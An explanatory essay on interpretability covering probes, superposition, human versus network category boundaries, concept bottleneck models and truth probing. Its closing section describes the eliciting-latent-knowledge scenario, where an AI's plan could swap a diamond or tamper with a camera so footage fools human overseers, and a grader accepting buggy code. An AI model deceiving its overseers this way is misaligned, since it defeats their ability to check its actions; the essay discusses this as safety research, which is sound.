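# Why Concepts Inside AI Systems Are Hard to Measure: Abstraction and Category Boundaries in Interpretability

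## What it takes to find a concept inside a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. People write the procedure that trains the network, and that procedure sets the numerical weights used in the arithmetic. A large language model has billions of these weights, and nobody writes down what any of them means. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to work out what a trained network has learned and how the network uses it. Much of their work is looking for concepts. For example, they try to find out whether anything inside a network corresponds to "dog" or "past tense", and if so, where.

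A concept here is a reusable way of grouping things, whether or not a word exists for it. The same things can be grouped in different ways. A zoologist groups penguins with sparrows because both are birds, while a zookeeper deciding which enclosures need a roof groups them with tortoises because neither can fly. A network learns its own groupings during training, and their category boundaries (the lines between what a concept includes and what it leaves out) may not match human ones. A researcher can therefore use a sound method and still report a concept that the network does not have.

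### Activations, directions and features

For every input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activation. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and a photograph of a cat produces the activation (0.5, 0.87), a car (0.5, −0.87) and a loaf of bread (−1, 0). Drawn as arrows from a common point, these activations are 120 degrees apart. A direction is a fixed line through this space, and the cat direction here runs along the cat photograph's arrow. To measure how much of the cat direction an activation contains, we multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in (0.5, 0.87) and add the results. The cat photograph scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1, while the car and the bread each score about −0.5.

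The first neuron alone does not distinguish cats from cars, because it reads 0.5 for both. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes a real neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which Goh and colleagues found in an image network.

The invented layer also holds three things in two neurons, which is possible only because their directions overlap. This arrangement is called superposition. The overlap makes the directions interfere with each other. A photograph with both a cat and a car gives (1, 0), and the score along the cat direction drops from 1 to 0.5. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so they have room for many directions that are nearly at right angles, which keeps the interference small. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from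 the Inside*, a survey of the field, still class superposition as a hypothesis about large language models. One reason is that polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

Researchers often use two tools in this work, probes and causal interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a labelled property from activations. To train one for "cat", a researcher would collect the activations for a few thousand labelled photographs and fit the line that best separates the cats from the rest. A causal intervention changes an activation, for example by subtracting the cat direction, to test whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

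The word "feature" causes more confusion than any of these because papers define it differently. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), it means a direction in activation space that corresponds to an interpretable concept. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), it means a unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), it means a human-interpretable property that the activations encode. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list four uses (neurons, directions, dictionary entries and nodes in a circuit), then adopt a more general definition, any subspace of a layer's representation. Under that definition, further evidence is needed to determine whether a feature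 means anything.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the part of the network that carries the information, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what the information is about, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. It is clearest to use "feature" only for the content, meaning a property of the input that the network itself represents, and to call the vehicle something else. Otherwise, readers can mistake evidence that a vehicle exists for evidence of what it represents.

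### Unit, label and test

To claim that a network has a certain concept in a certain place, a researcher has to choose an internal unit to measure, a human category to label it with, and a test of whether the two match.

Researchers can miss a concept by examining the wrong unit. Someone who inspected the neurons in the two-neuron layer one by one would conclude that the layer had no concept of a cat, although one direction in the layer represents cats. Looking for directions can fail too. Barez and colleagues review evidence that networks lay some concepts out along curved surfaces or spread them over several interacting subspaces. They also warn against concluding too much from a unit that works. Researchers have found a single direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not show that the direction is the only or main place where the model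 represents refusal.

Researchers can mislabel a unit even when it represents a concept well. Räz discusses network dissection, a method that finds the image regions to which a neuron responds most strongly and compares them with regions that a separate program has already labelled. Bau and colleagues used it to find that a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars had also learned to detect airplanes. But the labelling program has a fixed list of categories, so if the network's concept isn't on the list, the method can only give the closest match. A person who inspects the regions instead isn't limited to the list, but faces a deeper problem. The person may see a plane where the network is detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and if every photograph of one also shows the other, the photographs can't distinguish the two concepts. A method that lets users define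 a concept with their own example pictures has the same weakness, since any finite set of examples fits more than one concept.

The usual test is a probe's accuracy. Joshi and colleagues point out that high accuracy shows that an outside classifier can decode the property from the activations, not that the network uses it. Hewitt and Liang found that probes could also fit randomly assigned labels with no linguistic content. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a probe could extract a property and how much the model's performance depended on it. Several directions may also give the same accuracy, so a high score does not identify a single direction.

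Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets a stricter standard, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active on instances of the concept and if removing or changing that part also removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. By that standard, Freiesleben finds the evidence that single neurons represent concepts very weak.

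An invented example shows how an ordinary study could go wrong. A network is trained to predict which animals will escape from an enclosure without a roof. Its activations contain a clean direction for flying but no information about feathers or ancestry. A researcher who doesn't know this trains a probe for "bird", and the best direction the probe can find is the one for flying. The researcher then tests the probe on 1,000 animals.

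| Animals | Number | Human label | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying birds | 450 | bird | bird |
| Flightless birds | 30 | bird | not a bird |
| Bats | 20 | not a bird | bird |
| Others, none of which fly | 500 | not a bird | not a bird |

The probe matches the label on 950 animals out of 1,000, but it is wrong on every penguin, ostrich and bat. Its errors are exactly the animals in the sample that are birds but don't fly, or fly but aren't birds. Most people would still be happy with 95% accuracy and write that the network has a concept of birds. If the sample had contained no bats or flightless birds, accuracy would have been 100% and the mistake would have been invisible, while in a penguin colony accuracy would have been zero.

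An intervention might not expose the error either, because the unit is fine and the network really does use it. If the researcher suppresses the direction, the network stops predicting that sparrows escape, which is roughly what one would expect from deleting "bird". Only animals that fit one concept but not the other can help expose the error. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general point using the concepts of honesty and formality. If the honest sentences in a data set also happen to be the formal ones, the data support either label equally well. They propose treating a label as relative to the set of contrasts behind it.

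### Why the lines may fall elsewhere

The escape network learns "flies" because its training rewards only that. Real cases are similar but less tidy. Freiesleben cites a network that learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Using the snow lowered the error, which is all the training procedure measures. The inputs matter as much as the objective, because a network trained only on still photographs has no access to an animal's movement or bark.

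Räz points out that concepts inside a layer compete for limited space, and that which ones the layer represents depends on the whole set of classes the network must tell apart. For example, horns are useful for recognising cows but are not positive evidence for cats or dogs. If space is short enough, the network may compress concepts or store them mixed together.

People have limited memory too, but unlike a hidden layer, they also have to talk to each other. Colour words are the best-studied case. Speakers of different languages divide the same chart of colours into different numbers of named regions, and Zaslavsky and colleagues, whose work Räz describes, found that these divisions are close to the best possible trade-off between accuracy and economy. How a language balances the two seems to reflect how much its speakers need to say about colour. Freiesleben defines a concept as human if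 at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, and concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. The gap between human and network concepts may be narrower for language models, since they train on text that people wrote to be understood.

All of this measures the network against human categories, whose boundaries aren't fixed. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students in two separate sessions to judge whether items belonged to categories, using 540 pairs such as apple and fruit. On clear cases (a chair is furniture, a cucumber is not), the students agreed with each other and gave consistent answers in both sessions. On intermediate cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, they disagreed with each other and often reversed their own earlier answers. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*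 describes ratings collected by the psychologist James Hampton, in which people narrowly included sinks as kitchen utensils and narrowly excluded sponges.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the 1978 data and argues that similarity explains this. Feathers, wings and flight tend to occur together, and people have in mind an ideal bird with all three. They count something as a bird if its similarity to that ideal passes a threshold, with some attributes weighing more than others. A penguin can't fly but still passes. On this account, two minds could share every attribute but draw different boundaries, because one gives flight more weight or sets the threshold higher.

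More recent work finds that people differ even about common animals. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked roughly 900 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and asked a similar number of people about politicians. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time. The researchers estimate from the pattern of answers that people hold at least ten to thirty distinct versions of a common noun's meaning. The questions tested similarity rather than category membership, so the results do not show that half the population denies that penguins are birds. Still, this variation makes it harder to say whose concept a probe should match. A probe that misses on bookends is weak evidence of an alien category. A probe that misses on every penguin is much stronger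 evidence, because the human label for penguins is not in doubt.

### Wentworth's argument about ontology

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the trouble with units goes deeper than poor labels or too few examples. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) describes a route to making advanced AI safe in which researchers would understand a system's internal concepts well enough to find one that represents what people want, then write that target into the system in its own internal language. This requires reliable translation between the network's concepts and ours, which existing tools do not provide. Wentworth's example is a method for editing facts in a language model through small, structured changes to its weight matrices. The components that such methods pick out have repeatedly turned out to be polysemantic.

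Wentworth sums up his diagnosis in the slogan "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology." An ontology is the set of concepts and units into which someone divides a subject. The slogan comes from a discussion of how to divide up large projects. In his example, a manager assigns one team to pile up rocks and another to test widgets, and tells them to consult each other only about office space. The widget team then proposes to clear away all the rocks and to install a resonator that will shake the whole building. Neither plan affects the allocation of office space, so the manager approves both. The manager has to discover which divisions work well, because that depends on the problem.

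Wentworth thinks interpretability researchers who choose neurons, parts of weight matrices, or directions as the natural units are assuming that a structure carries meaning because it is easy to measure. On this view, polysemanticity, where one unit responds to several unrelated concepts, is a result of choosing the wrong unit. If a librarian sorted books by the colour of their spines, every shelf would hold several unrelated subjects, but that wouldn't show that the books had no subjects.

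Finding a concept inside a neural network requires working out which of the network's structures are natural units. This is a question about abstraction, or which summaries keep the information that matters and discard the rest. Human concepts need the same work, because translating a network's structures into human concepts is useless without an accurate description of those concepts. Wentworth calls abstraction a robust bottleneck, meaning a problem that stands in the way of many routes to safe AI. Researchers studying natural latents are trying to remove this bottleneck.

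One objection is that a neural network may contain no natural units to find. On this view, the world is complicated at every scale, so a network trained on it will be too, and any short description must leave out something that matters. Wentworth once believed this and reports that many people do. Barez and colleagues come close to it when they write that mapping a network onto a human-interpretable model inherently loses information, and that nobody knows how much.

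Wentworth answers that approximation does little harm as long as it holds everywhere. Suppose a measure never differs from what we want by more than ε. Then the option that scores best on the measure is at most 2ε worse than the true best, since the measure can overrate the first by ε and underrate the second by ε. Disasters come from measures that fail completely in some cases, like the Soviet target for the number of nails, which a factory could meet by making useless tacks. The bird probe fails this way on penguins, where its error is 100% even though its average error is 5%, so the bound does not apply.

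Some definitions do hold everywhere. If an engineer ensures only that a radio leak has zero correlation with a device's internal signals, an adversary can still use subtler statistics to recover information about them. Zero mutual information between the leak and the signals rules this out, because the leak then contains no information about them. Wentworth gives another example, from physics. In a box of colliding gas molecules, slight uncertainty about the starting positions soon makes nearly everything unpredictable except what follows from the total energy, so any observer who isn't omniscient ends up with the same summary. In biology, mutations can easily connect almost any regulating gene to any other, yet the actual regulatory networks look nothing like random ones and have a lot of structure that people can understand.

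These cases are good reasons to doubt that complexity is always irreducible. They are weaker evidence that a language model in particular has clean units, because they are all cases in which someone found a compact description, and nobody has listed the cases in which no one did. The argument is also hard to refute. Wentworth says that a modeller who needs an enormous decision tree to imitate a network has learned only that decision trees were the wrong choice, but one could say the same of any unit that failed. A method that derived units from the network and its training environment, with no human guess about their form, would support the argument if those units kept a single meaning on new kinds of input.

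Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one correct decomposition. Wentworth and many critics of current methods seem to share that assumption. A biologist may study an ecosystem, an organism or a cell, and none of these is the true level. Likewise, Williams and colleagues argue, the best way to divide a network may depend on whether one wants to control its outputs or to detect deception. On that view, researchers have some choice of ontology, but a decomposition still has to support prediction and intervention.

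In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts, and they add that it need not have any natural human description. A network may group things in ways people have no words for, which is why some researchers now try to coin new words for machine concepts. Barez and colleagues also observe that most interpretability research still concentrates on concepts people readily understand.

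Barez and colleagues ask what it means to understand a network mechanistically when several explanations can fit the same behaviour and the same causal evidence. They call this the ontology question. Their example is a feature that someone has labelled a "borzoi detector", a borzoi being a tall Russian hound with a long, narrow head. The label may reflect the researcher's choices as much as the network. Experiments can resolve some of this doubt. Photographs of salukis, which have similar heads, would help to show whether the feature responds to the breed or the muzzle. But Barez and colleagues also mention circuits that one researcher could explain by how information moves between positions in a text and another by the structure of the weight matrices. Both accounts could be accurate, and a test like the one with salukis would not decide between them.

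## Human categories compared with the groupings models make

Researchers can only use a probe to find a category they have already named. Psychologists have an older way to study categories without naming them first. They show a person three pictures and ask which one doesn't belong. Someone who picks the cake from a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake has grouped the two animals together, though nobody mentioned animals. This example comes from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), an article about how researchers at Google DeepMind gave image networks the same task.

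### The odd-one-out task

Researchers infer an image network's choice from its activations, because it can't select a picture directly. They compare the activations for each pair of pictures by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two activation vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Of the three pictures, the one outside the most similar pair counts as the network's odd one out.

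Lampinen and Greff also describe a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish. Most vision models choose the cat, because their representations depend more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. These invented scores would produce that answer:

| Pair | Similarity | Picture left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | 0.62 | Cat |
| Fox and cat | 0.55 | Starfish |
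| Starfish and cat | 0.31 | Fox |

The pair of fox and starfish has the highest score, so the cat is the odd one out and the network fails to match the human answer. The network gets no credit for scoring the pair of fox and cat almost as high.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used this task in *Human alignment of neural network representations* to compare a wide range of image networks with people. The human answers came from Hebart and colleagues, who had collected 1.46 million from 5,301 online workers, using pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Random guessing would match a third of the answers. No network could match them all, because people disagree about triplets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. Hebart and colleagues gave 1,000 of the triplets to 25 people each and estimated from the disagreement that the best possible score is about 67%.

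Larger networks agreed with people no more than smaller ones did. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what is in a photograph, had a correlation of only 0.099 with agreement with people. But it correlated strongly with performance on a different set of triplets, which the researchers built from the existing categories of another photograph collection. Networks that classify well seem to be good at reproducing the categories in labelled data sets, which is not the same as judging similarity as people do.

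Changing the training objective while keeping the architecture fixed substantially changed how well networks agreed with people, whereas changing the architecture while keeping the objective fixed had little effect. Among networks that learned without labels, those trained both to match two versions of the same picture and to tell different pictures apart agreed with people more than those trained only to match. Networks trained on pictures with captions, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, also agreed with people more.

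Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to close the gap with a linear transformation, which can rotate and stretch the space of activations but can't add information to it. They turned similarities into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the three exponentials. The scores in the table would give the fox and starfish a 37.5% chance of being the closest pair, the fox and cat 35.0%, and the starfish and cat 27.5%. They then fitted the transformation to raise the probability of the pair people chose. The transformation improved agreement with people on pictures the researchers had held back, and on two other data sets in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

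So the original networks already contained much of the information needed to group things as people do, but weighted it wrongly. This resembles Hampton's account of human disagreement, in which two people can know the same facts about penguins and still weigh flight differently. Weighting does not explain the whole difference, though, because the best transformed networks reached 60% to 61.5%, while a statistical model fitted directly to the human answers reached 64%. Networks trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion captioned images performed about equally well, which led the researchers to doubt that more data would close the gap.

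An overall score also hides large differences between concepts. The statistical model describes human answers with 45 readily interpretable dimensions, and the researchers sorted triplets by the dimension that mattered most. Networks represented food and animals well but represented royal objects and sports equipment poorly. On sports, networks trained only on ImageNet made many errors even where people reliably agree, while the captioned-image networks made almost none. Yet before the linear transformation, the captioned-image networks were among the worst at vehicles, so it would be hard to rank these networks by how human their concepts are without specifying the concepts.

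### Close categories and distant ones

A network can sort dogs, fish and lorries into the same categories as people do, yet fail to place dogs nearer to fish than to lorries. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* that this fault is common in vision models. One of their models placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

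To test the idea, the researchers collected new odd-one-out answers for three kinds of triplet, in a data set called Levels. Some triplets contained broadly different things, some required fine distinctions within a category, and some tested the boundary between categories. The researchers also trained the models to answer more like people. The existing human data covered too few pictures to train a large model directly without it losing other skills. So they first fitted a linear transformation to one strong model, which then matched 61.7% of held-back human answers. They used this teacher model to generate millions of artificial odd-one-out answers for ImageNet photographs, and trained other models on those answers. The table gives the range of scores across the models before and after training.

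| Kind of triplet | Before | After | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.09–57.38% | 65.70–68.56% | 61.92% |
| Fine distinctions | 46.04–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
| Category boundaries | 70.37–93.67% | up to 93.24% | 89.21% |

An ordinary image classifier had the lowest score in the table, 36.09%, which is barely better than guessing. Such classifiers scored over 80% on category boundaries, so they formed nearly the same categories as people do but arranged them in a way that was close to random by human standards.

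After training, the models exceeded the human agreement figure when the items were broadly different. This is possible because human agreement measures how often one person gives the answer most others give, and a model that reliably predicts the majority can give that answer more often than a typical person. The trained models were also less certain about triplets that took people longer to answer. Two versions of Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, did about as well as the better untrained vision models, or slightly better, but much worse than the trained ones.

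The training moved the lizards closer to other animals. It also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons in which models had to learn a category from a single labelled picture. On photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. At least for ordinary photographs, these human groupings help a network cope with unfamiliar pictures, so they are more than a local custom. However, in an earlier version of the paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) caution that human judgments contain flaws and contradictions, so matching them perfectly may not always be desirable.

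This training can give a network human groupings, but it doesn't reveal the ones the network already has. Someone studying how an existing classifier works would have to study it before this training.

### What language models put together

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, made a similar comparison for words, using more than 40 language models. They digitised human data from three classic psychology studies, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), which included the disputed bookends. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, a robin is a very typical bird, and a squash is a less typical fruit than an orange.

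The researchers used a standard clustering program to sort each model's embeddings of the items, the lists of numbers that represent the words, into as many groups as there were human categories. They scored the overlap between these groups and the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Every model did better than chance, and scores averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Model size again had little effect. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger.

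The models' embeddings only weakly reflected how typical people judge an item to be of its category. If they reflected typicality well, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The researchers ranked items by their similarity to the category name and compared this with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models. The layers that best separated the categories generally matched the human typicality rankings less well than the input layer did.

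Shani and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between compression and meaning. Large categories are economical, because a few labels cover everything, but they lump together things that differ. The researchers measure both costs in one formula, where a lower total is better:

L = I(X;C) + β × (1/|X|) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

The first term is complexity, which is how many bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. For |X| items, it equals log₂|X| minus the average over items of log₂ of the category's size. Eight animals in two categories of four have a complexity of 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The complexity is 0 bits if all eight share one category and 3 bits if each has its own. The second term is distortion, the average squared distance between an item's embedding eᵢ and the centre ē of its category. It is zero when every item has its own category and grows as categories become more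 mixed. The weight β sets how much distortion matters relative to complexity, and the researchers set it to 1.

The models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that support flexible reasoning.

That conclusion is less secure than the results on categories and typicality, because the clustering program forms its groups by minimising the same squared distances that the distortion term measures. Suppose an embedding were a single number, with a robin at 0, a sparrow at 1, a bat at 2, a penguin at 6 and a dog at 7. The program would group the robin, sparrow and bat, and put the penguin with the dog, for a distortion of 0.5. Zoologists would group the robin, sparrow and penguin, and put the bat with the dog. Their groups are the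 same sizes as the program's, so the complexity is the same, but the distortion is about 6.6. Categories made for almost any purpose other than minimising these distances would look inefficient on this measure.

The choice of purpose may also explain an apparent conflict with the work on colour words, which found that human categories are close to the best possible trade-off. That work measured how well a word lets a listener recover the colour a speaker meant. Shani and colleagues had no such external purpose and used closeness in the embedding space instead. They also found no correlation between a model's total and its score on a general knowledge test, so the efficiency they measured does not seem to make a model more capable.

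Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, reached a much more favourable result. They collected 4.7 million answers to odd-one-out questions from language models, including multimodal ones that take pictures as well as text. From these answers they inferred the dimensions along which the models seemed to compare objects. The dimensions were interpretable and grouped objects by meaning. According to Xinhua (2025), the 66 dimensions correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, and the multimodal models' choices were the most consistent with people's.

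The two findings are compatible, partly because the tasks differ. Given a robin, a penguin and a hammer, a model can pick the hammer as the odd one out without information about which bird is more typical. When objects come from many categories, most triplets are like this and can be answered largely from information about broad categories. Shani and colleagues also found that models and people agreed on broad categories.

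The measurements also differ. Shani and colleagues compared embeddings directly, whereas Du and colleagues used the models' answers, which are produced after all the layers have run. A distinction that has little effect on the distance between "robin" and "bird" may still affect an answer. Internal representations can also look more human-like if they are measured while the model is using the concept. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined the representations that language models form while inferring a concept from its context, and found that these predicted human judgments well.

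Both approaches have limitations for interpretability. A model's answers may reveal groupings that raw distances between embeddings miss, but they don't show where in the network those groupings are. Distances are measured at a specific place in the network, so a weak result may only mean that the researcher looked in the wrong one. Shani and colleagues also needed access to embeddings, so they could test only open models, none larger than 72 billion parameters, whereas researchers can collect answers from closed models too.

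### Reading a hierarchy from a model's mistakes

An image classifier spreads probability over all its possible answers. The answers ranked just below the top one show which categories it separates poorly. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) compare these lower-ranked answers with a human hierarchy of concepts.

Their method starts with the model's probability for each specific class, at the bottom of the hierarchy, and adds the probabilities together at each step up. The probability of "flower" is the sum of the probabilities for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower. The researchers then measure how much the uncertainty falls from each level to the next, using entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when all the probability is on one answer and rises as it spreads out. A large drop means that the model's uncertainty was mostly among classes that people also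 group together.

Three photographs show why this is useful. For each, a small image classifier divided its probability roughly 60/20/20 between three classes, an entropy of about 1.37 bits. For the first photograph, all three classes were kinds of tree, so at the next level up the model gives "tree" 100% and the entropy falls to zero. For another, the classes belonged to three unrelated groups, apparently including things like elephants and mushrooms, so moving up a level removes none of the uncertainty. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to group grey things, though one photograph can't establish this.

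For the remaining photograph, the model split its probability between shark, whale and dolphin. If the 60% was on shark, the next level up has 60% on fish and 40% on aquatic mammals, and the entropy falls only to 0.97 bits. This is a fairly serious confusion under the zoological hierarchy, but gills and blowholes are almost invisible in tiny photographs, so a model that has only those photographs could reasonably group large grey sea animals together. Boggust and colleagues therefore treat some mismatches as reasons to change the hierarchy. Across all the test images, they found that most of the classifier's mistakes were between classes in different human groups, often classes that shared visual properties such as colour.

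Human categories had faults in medicine too. The method works on any source of labels, so four medical experts used it to compare the diagnostic codes in a hospital data set with the World Health Organization's hierarchy of diseases. The data set's classifications did not always follow the official hierarchy, partly because of known problems in the hierarchy itself, a few of which the WHO had recently addressed. A model trained on those records would learn the hospital's categories, and a researcher who had only the official hierarchy might mistake them for categories that no human uses.

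The method reveals little about a model's groupings when the model is confident. If a classifier assigns 99% probability to the right answer, there is almost no uncertainty left to reduce, whatever the model's groupings are. The method also uses outputs as a proxy for internal representations, so it can distinguish a learned grouping from the effect of a blurred photograph only by averaging over many images.

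### Models that must use a human list

A concept bottleneck model has human categories built in. Experts write a list of concepts, such as "white upperparts" and "solid wing pattern" for birds. The model computes a score for each concept and then predicts the answer from those scores alone, usually by a weighted sum. It is trained to predict both the concepts and the answer. A person can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any concept score that is wrong.

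All this depends on which concepts are listed. If the task needs one that nobody listed, the model has to do without it or get the information another way. Some designs deliberately let information bypass the concepts. Information can also leak through the concept scores. For example, a score of 0.73 for "white upperparts", where 1 would be correct, may carry information about something else, in which case the label no longer describes what the score contains.

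Researchers study incomplete concept lists by shortening good ones. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, cuts a list for bird photographs from 112 concepts to 22 and one for animals from 85 to 9. In experiments with the bird photographs, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) found that human corrections did not help several leaky models when the list was incomplete. With all 112 concepts, corrections did improve the same kinds of model, though less than they improved models without leakage.

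*Measuring What Matters* (2026) traces such failures using artificial pictures of robots in which the missing concept is known. One type of model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. It encoded the missing concept, the shape of the robots' feet, but in a form that a predictor trained on familiar robots could not use for an unfamiliar type. When a person corrects a concept, another type of model replaces that concept's vector with a learned one for "present" or "absent". For concepts the model could not detect, those two vectors were nearly identical, so changing "absent" to "present" did almost nothing, and a user could not tell this from the label.

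A developer therefore needs a way to tell whether a list is good enough. *CBM-Bench* (2026) removes concepts from a model in order of importance, then starts with none and adds them back, tracking performance throughout. If performance recovers after only a few concepts return, those concepts provide most of the evidence for the model's predictions. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text to measure how well each concept's description matches each picture, then checks how selectively the list picks out the classes. Both methods assess the concepts already on the list but do not check for missing ones.

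Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for contradictions that a missing concept would cause. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but a diver who goes deep enough gets closer to both. The navigator can't make sense of this without adding a third concept, depth.

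The diagnostic tests for the same pattern inside a network. Each listed concept has a direction in activation space, and a sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations supplies many other, unlabelled directions. The test compares the signs of the similarities among two listed concepts and one unlabelled direction. Suppose the two concepts oppose each other, with a similarity of −0.3, and both also oppose the unlabelled direction, with similarities of −0.5 and −0.4. The product of the last two similarities is +0.2, which suggests that the concepts should go together. Because this conflicts with the concepts' negative similarity, Parisini and colleagues call the triplet frustrated, a term from the physics of magnets. The pair's frustration is the largest such product among the conflicting directions, and the average over all pairs is the score for the whole list.

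Ordinary similarity works poorly here because many directions in a network have nothing to do with the task. The researchers therefore train a separate classifier with no bottleneck and find which changes in activation would most affect its predictions in uncertain cases. They then count two directions as similar only to the extent that they affect the prediction in the same way. In 50 simulations of the navigation example, frustration under this measure was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one (p = 0.005). With ordinary similarity, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.118).

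They also derived how much harm a missing concept can do, assuming that concepts follow bell-shaped distributions and combine linearly. The best accuracy available from the listed concepts is

½ + (1/π) arctan √((K + 2A + R) / N)

K is the useful signal in the listed concepts. R is the part of the missing concept's signal that one can infer from them, and A is positive if this part supports the listed signal and negative if it works against it. N is random noise plus the part of the missing concept that one can't infer from the list. With K = 4, R = 1 and N = 3, the best accuracy is 83% if the missing concept supports the listed ones (A = 2) and 67% if it works against them (A = −2). If it is unrelated to them, A and R are both zero and accuracy is 77%. In 600 simulated data sets, bottleneck models and their concept scores were both less accurate under frustration. The unconstrained classifier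 did equally well whether the missing concept supported the listed ones or opposed them, so the task had not become harder.

The researchers then used real data. To detect sarcasm in news headlines, they listed positive and negative sentiment as concepts but left out sentiment intensity, which rises with both. To tell gulls from terns, they listed white upperparts and a gull-like shape but left out a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, frustration between the two listed concepts was lower in a model that also had the third. Adding the third concept had changed how the model represented the first two. Ordinary similarity again showed no difference between the models.

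This is promising, but the evidence from real data is thin. Both results have p = 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and come from ten splits of each data set, which overlap and so are not independent tests. The researchers also knew the missing concept beforehand and had picked it because it conflicted with the other two. Nobody has yet shown that the method can lead someone to a missing concept they hadn't thought of, which would also require working out what the unlabelled direction means. A missing concept that is unrelated to everything on the list, as in the 77% case, can make a model much less accurate without creating a contradiction or causing any frustration.

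## Probing for truth

Truth is a familiar concept, so researchers don't have to discover it, but it is hard to tell whether a direction inside a language model represents truth or one of several concepts that agree with it on most sentences. Researchers want to find a direction for truth because language models sometimes output falsehoods even when their activations carry the correct answer. For example, a model trained to imitate human writing may repeat a common misconception. If a probe could read truth directly, people could use it to check a model's answers, including answers too hard to check any other way.

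Truth is easily confused with at least three other properties of a statement: whether most people believe it, whether the speaker believes it, and whether a human grader would accept it. Suppose the speaker is Nina, a programmer who keeps goldfish. She knows of a bug in a program she has just written, and she thinks nobody has ever landed on the Moon. The grader can look up facts and test the program, but the tests miss the bug.

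| Sentence | True | Widely believed | Nina believes it | Grader accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A goldfish's memory lasts three seconds | no | yes | no | no |
| Nobody has ever landed on the Moon | no | no | yes | no |
| Nina's program has no bugs | no | no | no | yes |

A probe trained only on sentences like the one about Paris could have learned any of the four concepts, and a high score on more such sentences wouldn't show which. Adding myths and conspiracy theories to the training data would help rule out wide belief and Nina's belief. The sentence about the program is harder to handle. If the grader also labels the training data, that sentence will get the label "true", and training will reward the probe for learning what graders accept.

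Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list other properties that a probe might detect instead of truth, such as "true and easily verified online" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Researchers can rule out some of these by choosing sentences carefully, but not all, because they can only use sentences they can label.

### Translating a model's knowledge or predicting a human's answer

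*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the problem of the fallible grader into a research programme. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries it out. People then choose plans whose predicted footage looks good. But the footage can look good even when a plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have inferred that the tampering happens, so the information is somewhere inside it.

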